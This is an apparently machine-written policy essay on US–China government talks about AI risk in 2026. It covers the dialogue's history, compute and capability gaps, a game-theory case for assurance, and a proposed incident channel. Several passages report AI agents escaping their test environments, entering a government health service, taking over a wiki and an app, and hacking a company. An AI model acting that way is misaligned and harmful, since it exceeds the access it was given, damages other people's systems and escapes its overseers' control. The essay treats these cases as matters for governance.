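# Are Bilateral US–China Talks on AI Risk Worth Pursuing?

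## What the two governments have discussed so far, and the choice at issue

The United States and China build most of the world's strongest artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Since November 2023 their leaders and officials have met several times to discuss the dangers of these systems, first under President Joe Biden and then, after a long pause, under President Donald Trump. Here, "AI risk talks" means official US–China discussions of dangers from advanced AI, whether or not they aim at an agreement. In September 2026 Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, set up a standing forum for the talks, which the White House calls the Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue. They also agreed to open an incident channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. The record of talks is short, and both governments have published little of it.

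### The dangers and the vocabulary

The talks centre on frontier models, meaning AI models whose general capability is at or near the highest of their time. Two of the four dangers that come up most often are cyberattack and biological misuse. A capable model can find and exploit weaknesses in software, which gives a lone criminal the skills of a trained team. With biological misuse, the fear is that a model could help someone make or spread a dangerous pathogen.

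Loss of human control means that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot promptly stop it. A mild case dates from June 2026. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), OpenAI said that one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal exercise. The company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records.

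The remaining danger is a military accident. In May 2026, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing warned that one side could mistake an AI malfunction for a deliberate attack. The warning appears in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter article collecting Chinese views from that month.

These dangers give the two governments different reasons to talk. Terrorists and criminals who use AI to break into computers or make pathogens threaten both countries, so officials can discuss them as a common problem. A military accident would probably involve the two countries as opponents, and a useful conversation about that risk would touch on systems that both armed forces want to keep secret.

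Diplomats call talks between governments Track I and talks between experts outside government Track II. These experts can speak more freely than officials, but they cannot commit their governments to anything. A deliverable is something a meeting can announce, such as a statement, a working group or a communication channel. Export controls are US limits on selling China advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools, or renting it access to them. They are the main dispute in the background of every meeting described below.

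### From Woodside to the pause, 2023 to early 2026

Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023 and agreed that their governments should talk about AI risk. Officials then met once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The two sides sent rather different kinds of people and issued no joint statement. The two presidents met again in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

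*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* treats the Lima statement as a product of the Geneva meeting. The order of events is consistent with that but doesn't prove it, since the two presidents' staffs had plenty of other contact in the six months between the two. The Lima statement remains the most specific commitment of the Biden years, though it covers only one decision.

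No formal discussion of AI risk followed until May 2026. In the meantime, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called at Davos in January 2026 for the two governments to revive the Track I dialogue. A month later in Munich, former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks.

### The talks resume, May to September 2026

Trump visited Beijing on 13–15 May 2026. China's Foreign Ministry announced afterwards that the presidents had agreed to establish an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, but gave no details of its scope. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the talks would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors and could begin within four to eight weeks. Before the visit, Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, had hinted at something wider, a "race to the top" on safety.

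The first meeting came about eighteen weeks later. By July, officials were planning to hold it shortly before Xi's autumn visit to the United States, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Chinese state media and commentators attributed the American interest in talks to fear that Beijing was gaining the upper hand, Asia Times (2026) reported. Bessent took a combative tone in early September, warning that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*, 2026).

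Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on Sunday 20 September for trade talks that also covered AI. The state news agency's account, carried in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), mentions AI in one short sentence at the end. China's Commerce Ministry later described the session as the "first dialogue on AI" under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The American side proposed an alert system at the meeting for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

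The talks now run through economic officials. This helps because Bessent and He meet often and have their presidents' trust. But it also makes AI safety part of the same negotiations as tariffs and chips, where either side can trade cooperation on safety for other concessions or withhold it.

Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The presidents agreed on the dialogue and the incident channel. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), which found no major breakthrough. Soon afterwards, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, supported dialogue but warned that it must not drift toward "global governance", according to Stan. Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted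 to preserve the American lead, according to a Reuters story reposted as *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

### Shenzhen, and the November session

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent set out what Washington wanted next. He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping the technology subject to human judgement. He said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue.

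That meeting took place on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, and lasted about an hour. Bessent said on American television the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". A moment later he put it more narrowly, saying that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports both statements.

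The difference is large in practice. Some air defences must fire within seconds of detecting a missile, and a rule for "any" decision might forbid an automatic response that a rule for "major" actions would allow. Under either wording, the understanding would go well beyond Lima, which concerned only nuclear weapons. But it rests on Bessent's word. According to the Chinese state news agency's report, reproduced in Xiong (2026), *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, Xi called for AI to always remain under human control. The report contains no agreement on military decisions. Until Beijing publicly confirms one, it is safer to treat Bessent's account as an American description of a conversation.

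The public record does not show whether the separate November session of the SI Dialogue took place. On 17 November, two days before the leaders met, EconoTimes noted that the governments had not announced a date for it. As of 6 December, neither government appears to have announced that the session was held, and no list of participants is public. Officials may have met quietly, they may have counted the Shenzhen conversation as the promised exchange, or the session may have been postponed.

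Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the summit of the Group of 20 (G20) large economies in Miami in mid-December. The business known so far is tariff cuts on roughly $30 billion of goods in each direction and the trade truce. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the truce will expire on 10 January 2027. Neither government has published an AI agenda for Miami or made public who would staff the incident channel, what would count as an incident, or what a government should do after receiving a warning.

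### How the two sides describe the same meetings

Each government publishes its own summary of a meeting, known as a readout, and the American and Chinese versions often differ. *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) found that in May the White House promoted deals, while Beijing promoted a doctrine, "strategic stability", that the two sides defined differently. The autumn readouts on AI differ in smaller ways.

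| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the forum | US–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China–US AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange after September | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Subject matter | Risks and benefits; Bessent later added testing before release, human judgement and incident alerts | Risks and benefits, with no list of work areas |
| Human control, as discussed at Shenzhen | An agreement that humans take part in military decisions | A general call by Xi to keep AI under human control |

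The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Chinese side kept saying "AI", as in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the state news agency's first bulletin on the agreement. Agreeing to the new term may have been only a courtesy to a president who dislikes the older one. But the difference in wording could cause trouble later if American officials think the channel covers only the most advanced systems and Chinese officials think it covers AI in general.

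Nearly all the specific detail about the agenda comes from Bessent, and the Chinese texts neither confirm nor contradict it. Beijing has consistently said, in general terms, that it wants the exchange to continue. A spokesperson repeated this on 29 September, according to Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The documented common ground is therefore limited to a forum, a channel and a shared interest in "risks and benefits".

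### Five courses open to a government

A government that has to decide what to do about these talks has five broad courses, and it can combine some of them.

A government can decline to talk. Then, roughly as in the pause before May 2026, each country regulates its own companies, watches the other through intelligence and the press, and spends no officials' time on meetings. No information leaks through talks, and neither side makes concessions. But if an AI system does something alarming across a border, neither government has a practised way to ask the other about it.

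The dialogue can be limited to exchanging information. The two sides would describe how they test models, agree on definitions and warn each other of incidents, but promise nothing about what they will build. This option is closest to the SI Dialogue as Bessent describes it, and it has support among Chinese experts. Xiao called a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and recommended narrow work on evaluation methods, joint exercises and incident communication. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, also told EconoTimes that cooperation might begin with non-sensitive technical information, though he warned that distrust could get in the way.

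Talks can also be combined with economic pressure, as Washington is already doing. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Bessent holds that the understanding on military decisions has "nothing to do with competition". Washington could instead offer to loosen the controls in return for Chinese commitments on safety, but no public statement shows that it has done so. Asia Times reported that Chinese commentators mostly expect further curbs to push Chinese firms toward self-sufficiency. If they are right, the pressure would have less effect each year.

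A more ambitious government could seek binding limits, such as a ban on certain military uses or a ceiling on the capability of new models. Such limits need verification, meaning ways to check that a party keeps its promises without relying on its word. Neither government has publicly proposed a ceiling on capability, and Trump's reluctance about guardrails and Kratsios's warning both make one seem less likely. Limits on AI in nuclear command have better prospects. Sun Chenghao, also of Tsinghua University, wants the two countries to build on the Lima statement by agreeing on "red lines" for such uses, since he considers a total ban unrealistic.

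Lastly, a government can work through multilateral forums such as the United Nations or the G20. Beijing speaks favorably of this option. When a reporter asked about a new US agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains, the Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning objected to "closed and exclusive" small circles, according to a Chinese news agency report (曾, 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*). China had itself formed AI partnerships with 28 nations in July. Washington, by contrast, has asked the G20 not to govern AI at all, so the G20's Miami summit is an unpromising place to start.

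The best course may not be the same for both governments. An American official has to ask whether talks would reduce the danger from Chinese models, and from terrorists who might obtain them, without causing the United States to lose its lead. Chinese officials have different concerns. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai writes that China would accept mutual exchange but would refuse to be "folded passively" into rules that Washington defines alone. The chip controls give Chinese officials reason to suspect that this would happen.

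Other countries also have a stake in these talks but do not take part in them. The OpenAI model that strayed in June entered an Australian system, and a direct line between Washington and Beijing would not have warned the Australian government. A government in that position has reason to support the talks if they make such incidents rarer, and to oppose them if the two largest AI powers start treating them as a substitute for informing other countries.

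## Whether Washington and Beijing are the two parties that matter

If an American company's model can get into an Australian health system, it is fair to ask why the talks should involve only Washington and Beijing. The usual argument for direct talks has four steps:

1. The United States and China build nearly all frontier AI.
2. Harm from either country's models crosses borders, so neither government can protect its people by regulating only its own companies.
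3. Neither country will restrain itself while it doesn't know what the other is doing.
4. So no arrangement to reduce the danger can work without both.

The first two steps hold up well, although the two countries are far from equal. The third is too strong, and weakening it means narrowing the fourth.

### How concentrated frontier AI is

Frontier models need many specialised chips, which are easier to count than skill. *Geopolitics of AI*, a running data collection from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that 72% of the AI computing power acquired since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that the American share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but they are weaker on average.

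The totals since 2022 leave about 18% for all other countries together, more than China's share. But no other country ranked above China when Epoch AI compared the performance of large chip clusters in May 2025. China had 15% of the total, and Germany, Japan and France had marginal shares.

Training of the strongest models is even more concentrated. The writer Dror Poleg, using data up to August 2026, found that the two countries account for nearly all the estimated computing power used to train frontier models.

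Much smaller figures for China also circulate, but they measure production instead. Chris McGuire, who led US–China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council, wrote in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* in spring 2026 that China would produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms that year. In testimony in June, David Feith cited an estimate of 62,000 to 160,000 top-grade chips from Huawei, China's main AI chipmaker, against 6.89 million for the United States.

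These figures cover the chips China makes in a year, while the 10% covers all the chips it has, including those bought abroad or smuggled in. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's computing power, but its range runs from less than half that many chips to more than double. The 10% could therefore be noticeably too high or too low. It also leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, because it counts chips by location.

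Estimates of the overall American advantage in computing power range from about seven to one (Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*) to nine to one (Parrack 2026, *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*). The gap between individual companies is smaller. Parrack estimates that one leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, and that this makes its research roughly 1.9 times as fast, because doubling the number of experiments does not double the rate of discovery.

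### Why estimates of the capability gap disagree

The capability gap is the time by which the best Chinese models trail the best American ones. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body, has published two of the more careful estimates of this gap. In April 2026, it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had seen. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covered a newer model from Z.ai, also known as Zhipu.

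Other publications give a percentage difference in test scores. MeriTalk reported the figure from Stanford University's AI Index, and *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported one from Bloomberg Intelligence. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives the lowest recent figure from the Chinese state press.

| Source | Date in 2026 | Comparison | Chinese models behind by |
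|---|---|---|---|
| MeriTalk | March | Top model from each country | 2.7% |
| CAISI | April | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier | About 8 months |
| McGuire | Spring | The two countries overall | 8 months |
| *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* | June | Model performance scores | 6% |
| CAISI | July | GLM-5.2 and the American models it matched | About 6 months overall, 4 in cyber |
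| China Daily | October | Top models | About 3% |
| Freedom Frequency | November | Leading laboratories | 6–9 months |

The gap in percentages and the gap in months can both be right. Scores on a fixed test tend to bunch together near the top, so a Chinese model that scores 3% below the best American model may still have reached its score half a year after the first American model did.

The choice of test matters as well. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat new models from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding (building the visible parts of websites and apps). Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) took its title from that kind of result. But in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers placed the model's hacking skills well below those of the newest frontier models.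 Developers can also tune a model to public tests. DeepSeek V4 did worse in CAISI's private testing than in DeepSeek's own report, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*.

Timing also makes the gap hard to measure, because a strong Chinese release narrows it and the next American release widens it again. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 therefore gives one figure for the current gap and another for the long-run trend, and admits that a trend line can hide a real change in the trend.

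CAISI's time comparison covers only publicly released models. American companies sometimes hold back their strongest work, so the true gap may be wider, but nobody outside the Chinese laboratories knows how much they are holding back.

Six to nine months is a reasonable working figure for the gap in general ability, but it is probably too long for hacking. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), working with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, reported on a new Zhipu model that an American developer had examined in September. The model could build complete cyberattack programs about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that the overall gap could grow to nine months as the United States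 tightens its controls.

### Harm, ignorance and restraint

This year's incidents support the second step. Parrack reports that OpenAI's agents, after escaping their test environments, took over a German software wiki to use as a message board and got into a parks app in New South Wales. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. In late September and early October, an attacker breached several large South Korean banks with a Chinese-made hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model, according to public reports cited by the House committees.

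The foreign victims in these cases were in Germany, Australia and South Korea, so the incidents are better evidence of a danger to everyone than of a special danger between the US and China. They were also fairly small. The claim that a pandemic or a lasting loss of control would cross borders too is an inference, though it's easy to believe.

The third step is harder to defend. Matt Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, gives the best case for it. He argues that leaders who know nothing about the other side's tests and safeguards will assume it has given up on safety in order to win. But Sheehan also expects each country to act on safety for its own reasons, whatever the other does. Over the past four years, China has built a compulsory registration and testing system for AI models without any matching promise from Washington. On the American side,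 *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI told the United Nations Security Council in September that his company had slowed its own development before and would do so again.

These examples have limits. China's early rules aimed to control information online, and OpenAI's recent pauses came after its own agents had caused trouble. In both cases restraint served the party that showed it. A president would find it much harder to hold back a valuable but possibly dangerous model while believing that the other country was racing ahead.

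Governments can also learn a lot without talking. Most Chinese laboratories publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, so CAISI can test them without asking Beijing. Chinese officials cannot examine OpenAI's or Anthropic's closed models in the same way. Neither side can see the other's unreleased models. Nor can officials tell from a downloaded model how seriously the other government takes a given risk, but Sheehan thinks they can pick this up in conversation, even when they don't trust each other.

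But more knowledge might not produce more restraint. McGuire argues that fear of falling further behind drives Beijing's AI policy. If he is right, Chinese officials who learned that the American lead was larger than they thought might speed up AI development. A more defensible version of the third step is that ignorance makes restraint that requires sacrifice harder to begin and sustain.

Some arrangements work without both governments. British and American testers published their assessment of Kimi K3 before its weights were due to be released, and Australia can ask OpenAI directly to report incidents. Limits on what frontier developers build or release would probably need both. If only Washington banned the release of models above a certain level of hacking skill, a Chinese company would probably publish an equivalent within months. A ban by Beijing alone would leave American laboratories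 free to carry on with most of the world's chips.

### One leader and one follower

One objection, based on the compute figures, is that the United States may set the pace while China follows, in which case Washington needs no partner. The House committees report that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models and copy their abilities, a practice called distillation. If much of China's progress depends on copying, slower American progress would slow China too.

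Washington also strongly influences how closely China follows the United States in AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give the country more computing power than it could make at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

But a country that is behind in AI can still do the damage. Five months' warning of a new hacking ability gives defenders time to repair important software, but it doesn't stop that country from getting the ability. China also has leverage. It possesses some 90% of the rare earths needed to make semiconductors, according to *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026).

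The American lead over China in AI matters more for the terms of a deal. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not agree to slow down if that keeps it permanently in second place. McGuire wants to widen the lead before seeking an agreement, but even he accepts that dealing with non-state attackers will require Chinese cooperation in the long run.

### Companies, and models that anyone can download

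Private firms hold much of the knowledge and computing power relevant to the talks. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. When OpenAI's agents misbehaved, the company itself notified the affected organisations. US officials can't warn Beijing about an incident that nobody has reported to them.

That is a good reason to include the companies, but not to leave out the governments, because companies cannot commit a country and they disagree among themselves. At the Security Council, Altman and Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for shared incident reporting. Clement Delangue of Hugging Face, a company that OpenAI's models had hacked, told the same meeting that the bigger risk was control of AI by a few companies and countries. Governments can at least require firms to report incidents and test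 their models, so the incident channel will depend on each country's own reporting rules.

Open-weight models pose a more serious problem, because nobody can recall them, and a promise between two presidents would not affect copies already on other people's machines. In *Two Loops*, Luong (2026) counted more than 100,000 models derived from the Qwen family, made by the Chinese company Alibaba. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. The House committees say that a user can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's model for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

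The spread of open-weight models also helps defenders. Delangue said his team tried to fight off the attack with closed American models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work, so the team used an open Chinese model instead. A ban on open weights would therefore take a useful tool away from defenders, as well as hurting business.

The two governments can still influence future frontier models, since few developers outside their territory can train one. The House committees note reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced systems. But this influence may shrink as smaller models improve. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matched Grok 4 on several tests with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. This is far from matching it on everything, but it suggests that a rule aimed only at the largest models would miss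 a growing number of capable models.

### Countries that hold part of the supply chain

American and Chinese laboratories both depend on hardware from elsewhere. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI. The Dutch company ASML is the only company that makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and the Dutch government bars it from selling them to China. Japanese companies supply other chipmaking equipment and specialised chemicals.

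South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. This gives South Korea unusually direct influence over China's AI progress. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that without foreign memory the share could fall to around 1% by 2028. It also estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to chip supply shocks.

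Britain's strengths are research and testing. Google DeepMind is based in London, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) took part in the Kimi K3 assessment.

A country that has such a company may not control it. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) divide the supply chain into 14 layers and 137 elements, and record where firms have their headquarters and where they operate. Companies based in Switzerland hold nine positions in the chain, but only one of those positions is in Switzerland. Liu and Turobov point out that neither a headquarters nor local operations proves government control. Google DeepMind, for example, is based in London but has an American parent company.

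How much countries such as Taiwan and the Netherlands matter depends on the proposal. The United States and China could compare testing methods without them, but a ceiling on computing power would be much harder to maintain without their help, because either side could try to evade it by buying more chips and outsiders would struggle to count how many each side had. Epoch AI's count relies on nearly all advanced AI chips being packaged in Taiwan, where customs records can track them. But even if supply stopped completely, existing chips would keep running and published models would still circulate.

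### Which version of the argument survives

The claim that both governments are necessary holds for limits on how capable frontier models become and which ones developers release. Neither government can impose such a limit on the other's companies, and companies in either country could soon undo a limit that didn't bind them. This holds even if the two countries are not equal, and whether the capability gap is four months or nine. It would no longer hold if China fell so far behind that its models posed no serious danger, or if a third country learned to build equivalent models. Neither is the case in December 2026.

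Washington and Beijing cannot manage AI risk on their own. Warnings depend on companies reporting what went wrong, limits on chips depend on the countries that make chips and chipmaking equipment, and much of the harm from open-weight models will come from users neither government controls. Other countries' fear of being excluded is therefore a practical problem as well as a diplomatic one, because some of them would have to help carry out any agreement.

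## What talks can achieve without a binding agreement

Neither government has offered to limit what its companies build, so for now any benefit from AI risk talks has to come from what officials tell each other. They could correct mistaken beliefs about how much the other country does for safety, or share methods that make AI systems safer. They could also warn each other of an incident before it spreads, or before someone mistakes it for an attack.

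### Correcting false beliefs about the other side

An American president who assumes the worst about Chinese safety testing will see time spent testing American models as time lost, and will press companies to move faster. Officials in Beijing will see the hurry, conclude that Washington has stopped caring about safety, and relax their requirements, as the president had feared. Talks can interrupt this cycle early if they show that the other country tests more than outsiders thought. Bessent described a similar purpose in his November speech, which was to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

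Sheehan thinks foreigners often badly misunderstand Chinese regulation. In talks, an American official who believed that Beijing controls only political speech would learn that experts from industry and universities help write its technical standards, and that regulators are now working on safeguards for AI agents.

Sheehan hopes to build confidence in the other side's understanding of the danger, not in its intentions. If a Chinese official says that the government takes loss of control seriously, an American can ask which models it tested, how, and what happened when one failed. Such questions are hard to answer for someone who hasn't done the work. Sheehan accepts that understanding a risk doesn't guarantee action on it. On the Chinese side, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) also argues for practical cooperation alongside competition.

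Talks may, however, show one government that the other is less cautious than it had believed. Trump told the United Nations on 22 September that he rejected efforts to regulate AI, and compared worries about its safety to "hoaxes". After meeting Xi, he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety* (Prescott, 2026) reports both remarks. A Chinese official who took them at face value would lower his estimate of American caution, and further meetings might only confirm that lower estimate.

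Thorbecke (2026) observes in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* that the strongest pressure on American AI companies to hurry seems to come from one another, although AI executives often say that China leaves them no choice. Better information about Beijing would not remove the pressure from domestic competitors.

### When a change of belief changes the choice

A simple game shows when better information would matter. Suppose the United States and China each decide, without seeing the other's decision, whether to test their next models carefully or rush them out. The numbers are invented and represent how well each country does overall, counting both safety and competitive position. The American result comes first in each pair.

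| | China tests | China rushes |
|---|---|---|
| United States tests | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| United States rushes | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both countries do best when both test their AI models. But a country that tests alone gets the worst result, since it falls behind and still faces danger from the other's untested models. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each player is willing to cooperate but first needs assurance that the other will.

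Let *p* be the probability Washington assigns to Beijing testing. If Washington tests, it gets 4 when Beijing tests and 0 when Beijing rushes, so it gets 4*p* on average. If Washington rushes, it gets 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) on average, or 2 + *p*. Testing is better when 4*p* > 2 + *p*, which is true when *p* is above two thirds.

At *p* = 0.5, testing earns 2 and rushing earns 2.5, so Washington rushes. If talks raise *p* to 0.7, testing earns 2.8 and rushing earns 2.7, so Washington tests, even though neither side has promised anything. The same calculation applies to Beijing. The margin is small, though, and if talks raised *p* only to 0.6, both countries would still rush.

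Now suppose a country that rushes alone gets 5 instead of 3, perhaps because a few months' lead would bring a lasting military advantage. Rushing then earns 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*, which is more than testing earns whatever the value of *p*. Even if Washington were certain that Beijing would test, it would rush, because 5 is more than 4. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and better information about the other side's plans cannot solve it. The payoffs have to change, for example through an agreement with penalties or a new view of how dangerous rushing is.

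As the payoff for rushing alone rises from 3 to the turning point of 4, the confidence Washington needs that Beijing will hold back rises from two thirds to certainty. So a lot depends on what leaders think they would gain by winning alone. Bessent's warning that nothing else would matter if China won the AI race implies a payoff well above 4. A leader who fears losing control of a rushed model would put it much lower.

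The game is a crude model because companies make many of these decisions, testing is a matter of degree, and each government sees some of what the other does before it chooses.

### Why assurances are hard to believe

Even when a government that rushes alone gets only 3, Washington may have little reason to believe what Beijing says. Game theorists use "cheap talk" for messages that the sender gives up nothing to send, that bind nobody and that the listener can't check. In 1990 Robert Aumann, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, pointed out that the sender of such a message may want the same response whatever it plans to do. A Chinese government that has already decided to rush gets 3 if Washington tests and only 2 if Washington rushes, so it too wants Washington to think that China is careful. Careful and reckless governments would therefore send the same message, and Washington would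 learn nothing from it. American assurances to Beijing have the same weakness.

If Beijing has not yet decided whether to test or rush, and expects Washington to believe its promise to test, it does better by testing (a payoff of 4) than by rushing (a payoff of 3). Talks can therefore work when they come before the decision and each side thinks it has convinced the other. The second condition is hard to meet between governments that suspect each other.

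If Washington starts with a 0.5 probability that China is careful, evidence must be more than twice as likely to come from a careful China as from a reckless one to raise that probability above two thirds. Reaching 0.7 requires a ratio of about 2.3. The ratio for a polite statement about the importance of safety is far lower.

A government might show that it is cautious by holding back a valuable model until the model passes its tests, because a reckless government would not give up the time and money. Prescott notes that in summer 2026 the Trump administration severely restricted the release of Anthropic's Fable model but soon lifted the restrictions. Beijing could read the episode as real caution or as a brief interruption.

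Claims are more believable when the listener can check them. CAISI can already check what Chinese officials say about an open-weight model. American officials would have to give Chinese testers some access to a closed model, or at least detailed test results, to make their claims about it equally believable.

Repeated meetings also deter lying, because a delegation that misdescribes its tests at one session may be caught by the next, and the other side will then discount everything else it says. This works only while both sides care about future meetings, and a government might not care about them if it expected one decisive lead to settle the race.

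### Safety in parallel

Sheehan's "safety in parallel" avoids much of this difficulty. Each country makes its own AI safer for its own reasons, and exchanges with the other country help it do so better. A binding agreement would be a bonus. Sheehan believes careful testing is often worthwhile even for a country that does it alone. If the lone tester's payoff in the game were 2.5 instead of 0, testing would be better than rushing whatever the other country did, so neither would need assurance that the other would test too.

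Sharing methods can move the payoffs in that direction. Suppose researchers in one country find a good way to test whether a model can discover new pathogens or evade its operators' control. Officials describe the test to the other side, or experts do so in Track II meetings if the test is less sensitive. The other country's developers run it, find a fault they would have missed, and fix it before release. The country that shared the test benefits too, because an accident abroad could harm its own people.

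The effect does not require Washington to trust Beijing more. If quicker and cheaper tests raised the payoff from testing alone from 0 to 1.5, then at *p* = 0.5 testing would earn 2.75 and rushing would still earn 2.5, so Washington would switch to testing.

Some safety methods also help developers build stronger models, and a test for a dangerous ability can come close to instructions for creating it. Sheehan's rule is to share what adds much more to safety than to capability. For example, a country should probably share a technique that makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, even with an adversary. The rule is sensible but hard to apply because there is no agreed way to measure safety or capability. Where the details are too risky to share, Sheehan would have officials discuss their general approach to testing instead.

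Sheehan also opposes offering chip concessions in exchange for safety measures, because he thinks a government that improves its testing only to win a concession will do it half-heartedly. If a concession is all Chinese officials want, he says, Americans should walk away. The September talks kept chips and safety separate, at least formally. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Greer said chip controls were excluded, although Beijing has long wanted to reopen them.

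Neither government has yet announced giving the other a test or a safeguard. Sheehan concedes that the approach may not be enough. It helps least when safety requires a real sacrifice, such as holding back a profitable model, because each side then still has to worry about what the other will do.

### How a warning would have to travel

In spring 2026 an intelligence analyst with US special operations forces used an AI chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The resulting report wrongly said the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft took off and troops assembled to board the ship before a senior analyst reread the report and the military called off the operation. CNN revealed the episode on 18 September, citing four sources, according to *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (Wang Zhiyuan, 2026), a commentary on the Chinese site Huxiu. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's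 Foreign Ministry said it was not aware of the matter.

Two days after CNN's report, Bessent proposed an alert system to He Lifeng. Wang suggests the two events are connected, but neither government has linked them, and the dates alone don't prove a link. Bessent described the system as a channel for communication, not a treaty.

The US and Chinese governments could use a warning channel if, for example, an American company's AI agent escaped a test and started tampering with a Chinese power company's computers. For the channel to work, they have to settle who sends a warning, what triggers it, what it contains, which technical experts read it, and how the other side replies.

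The American company would probably notice first, so it has to tell an American official who is authorised to tell Beijing. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Karson and Koh suggest that the US State Department could run the American end of the channel with CAISI's help, and the Foreign Ministry could run the Chinese end with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main AI regulator. They prefer civilian agencies because political quarrels tend to disrupt military contacts first.

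The official then needs a rule to decide whether an event is serious enough to use the channel. Karson and Koh propose covering sudden events in which an AI system endangers life or property and an urgent, large-scale response is necessary. Tampering with a power supply would qualify, but most of this year's known incidents, such as the one involving the parks app in New South Wales, would not. A much lower threshold would overwhelm the channel with reports. Wang cites the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, which recorded 306 cases of AI systems escaping control in July, or about ten a day.

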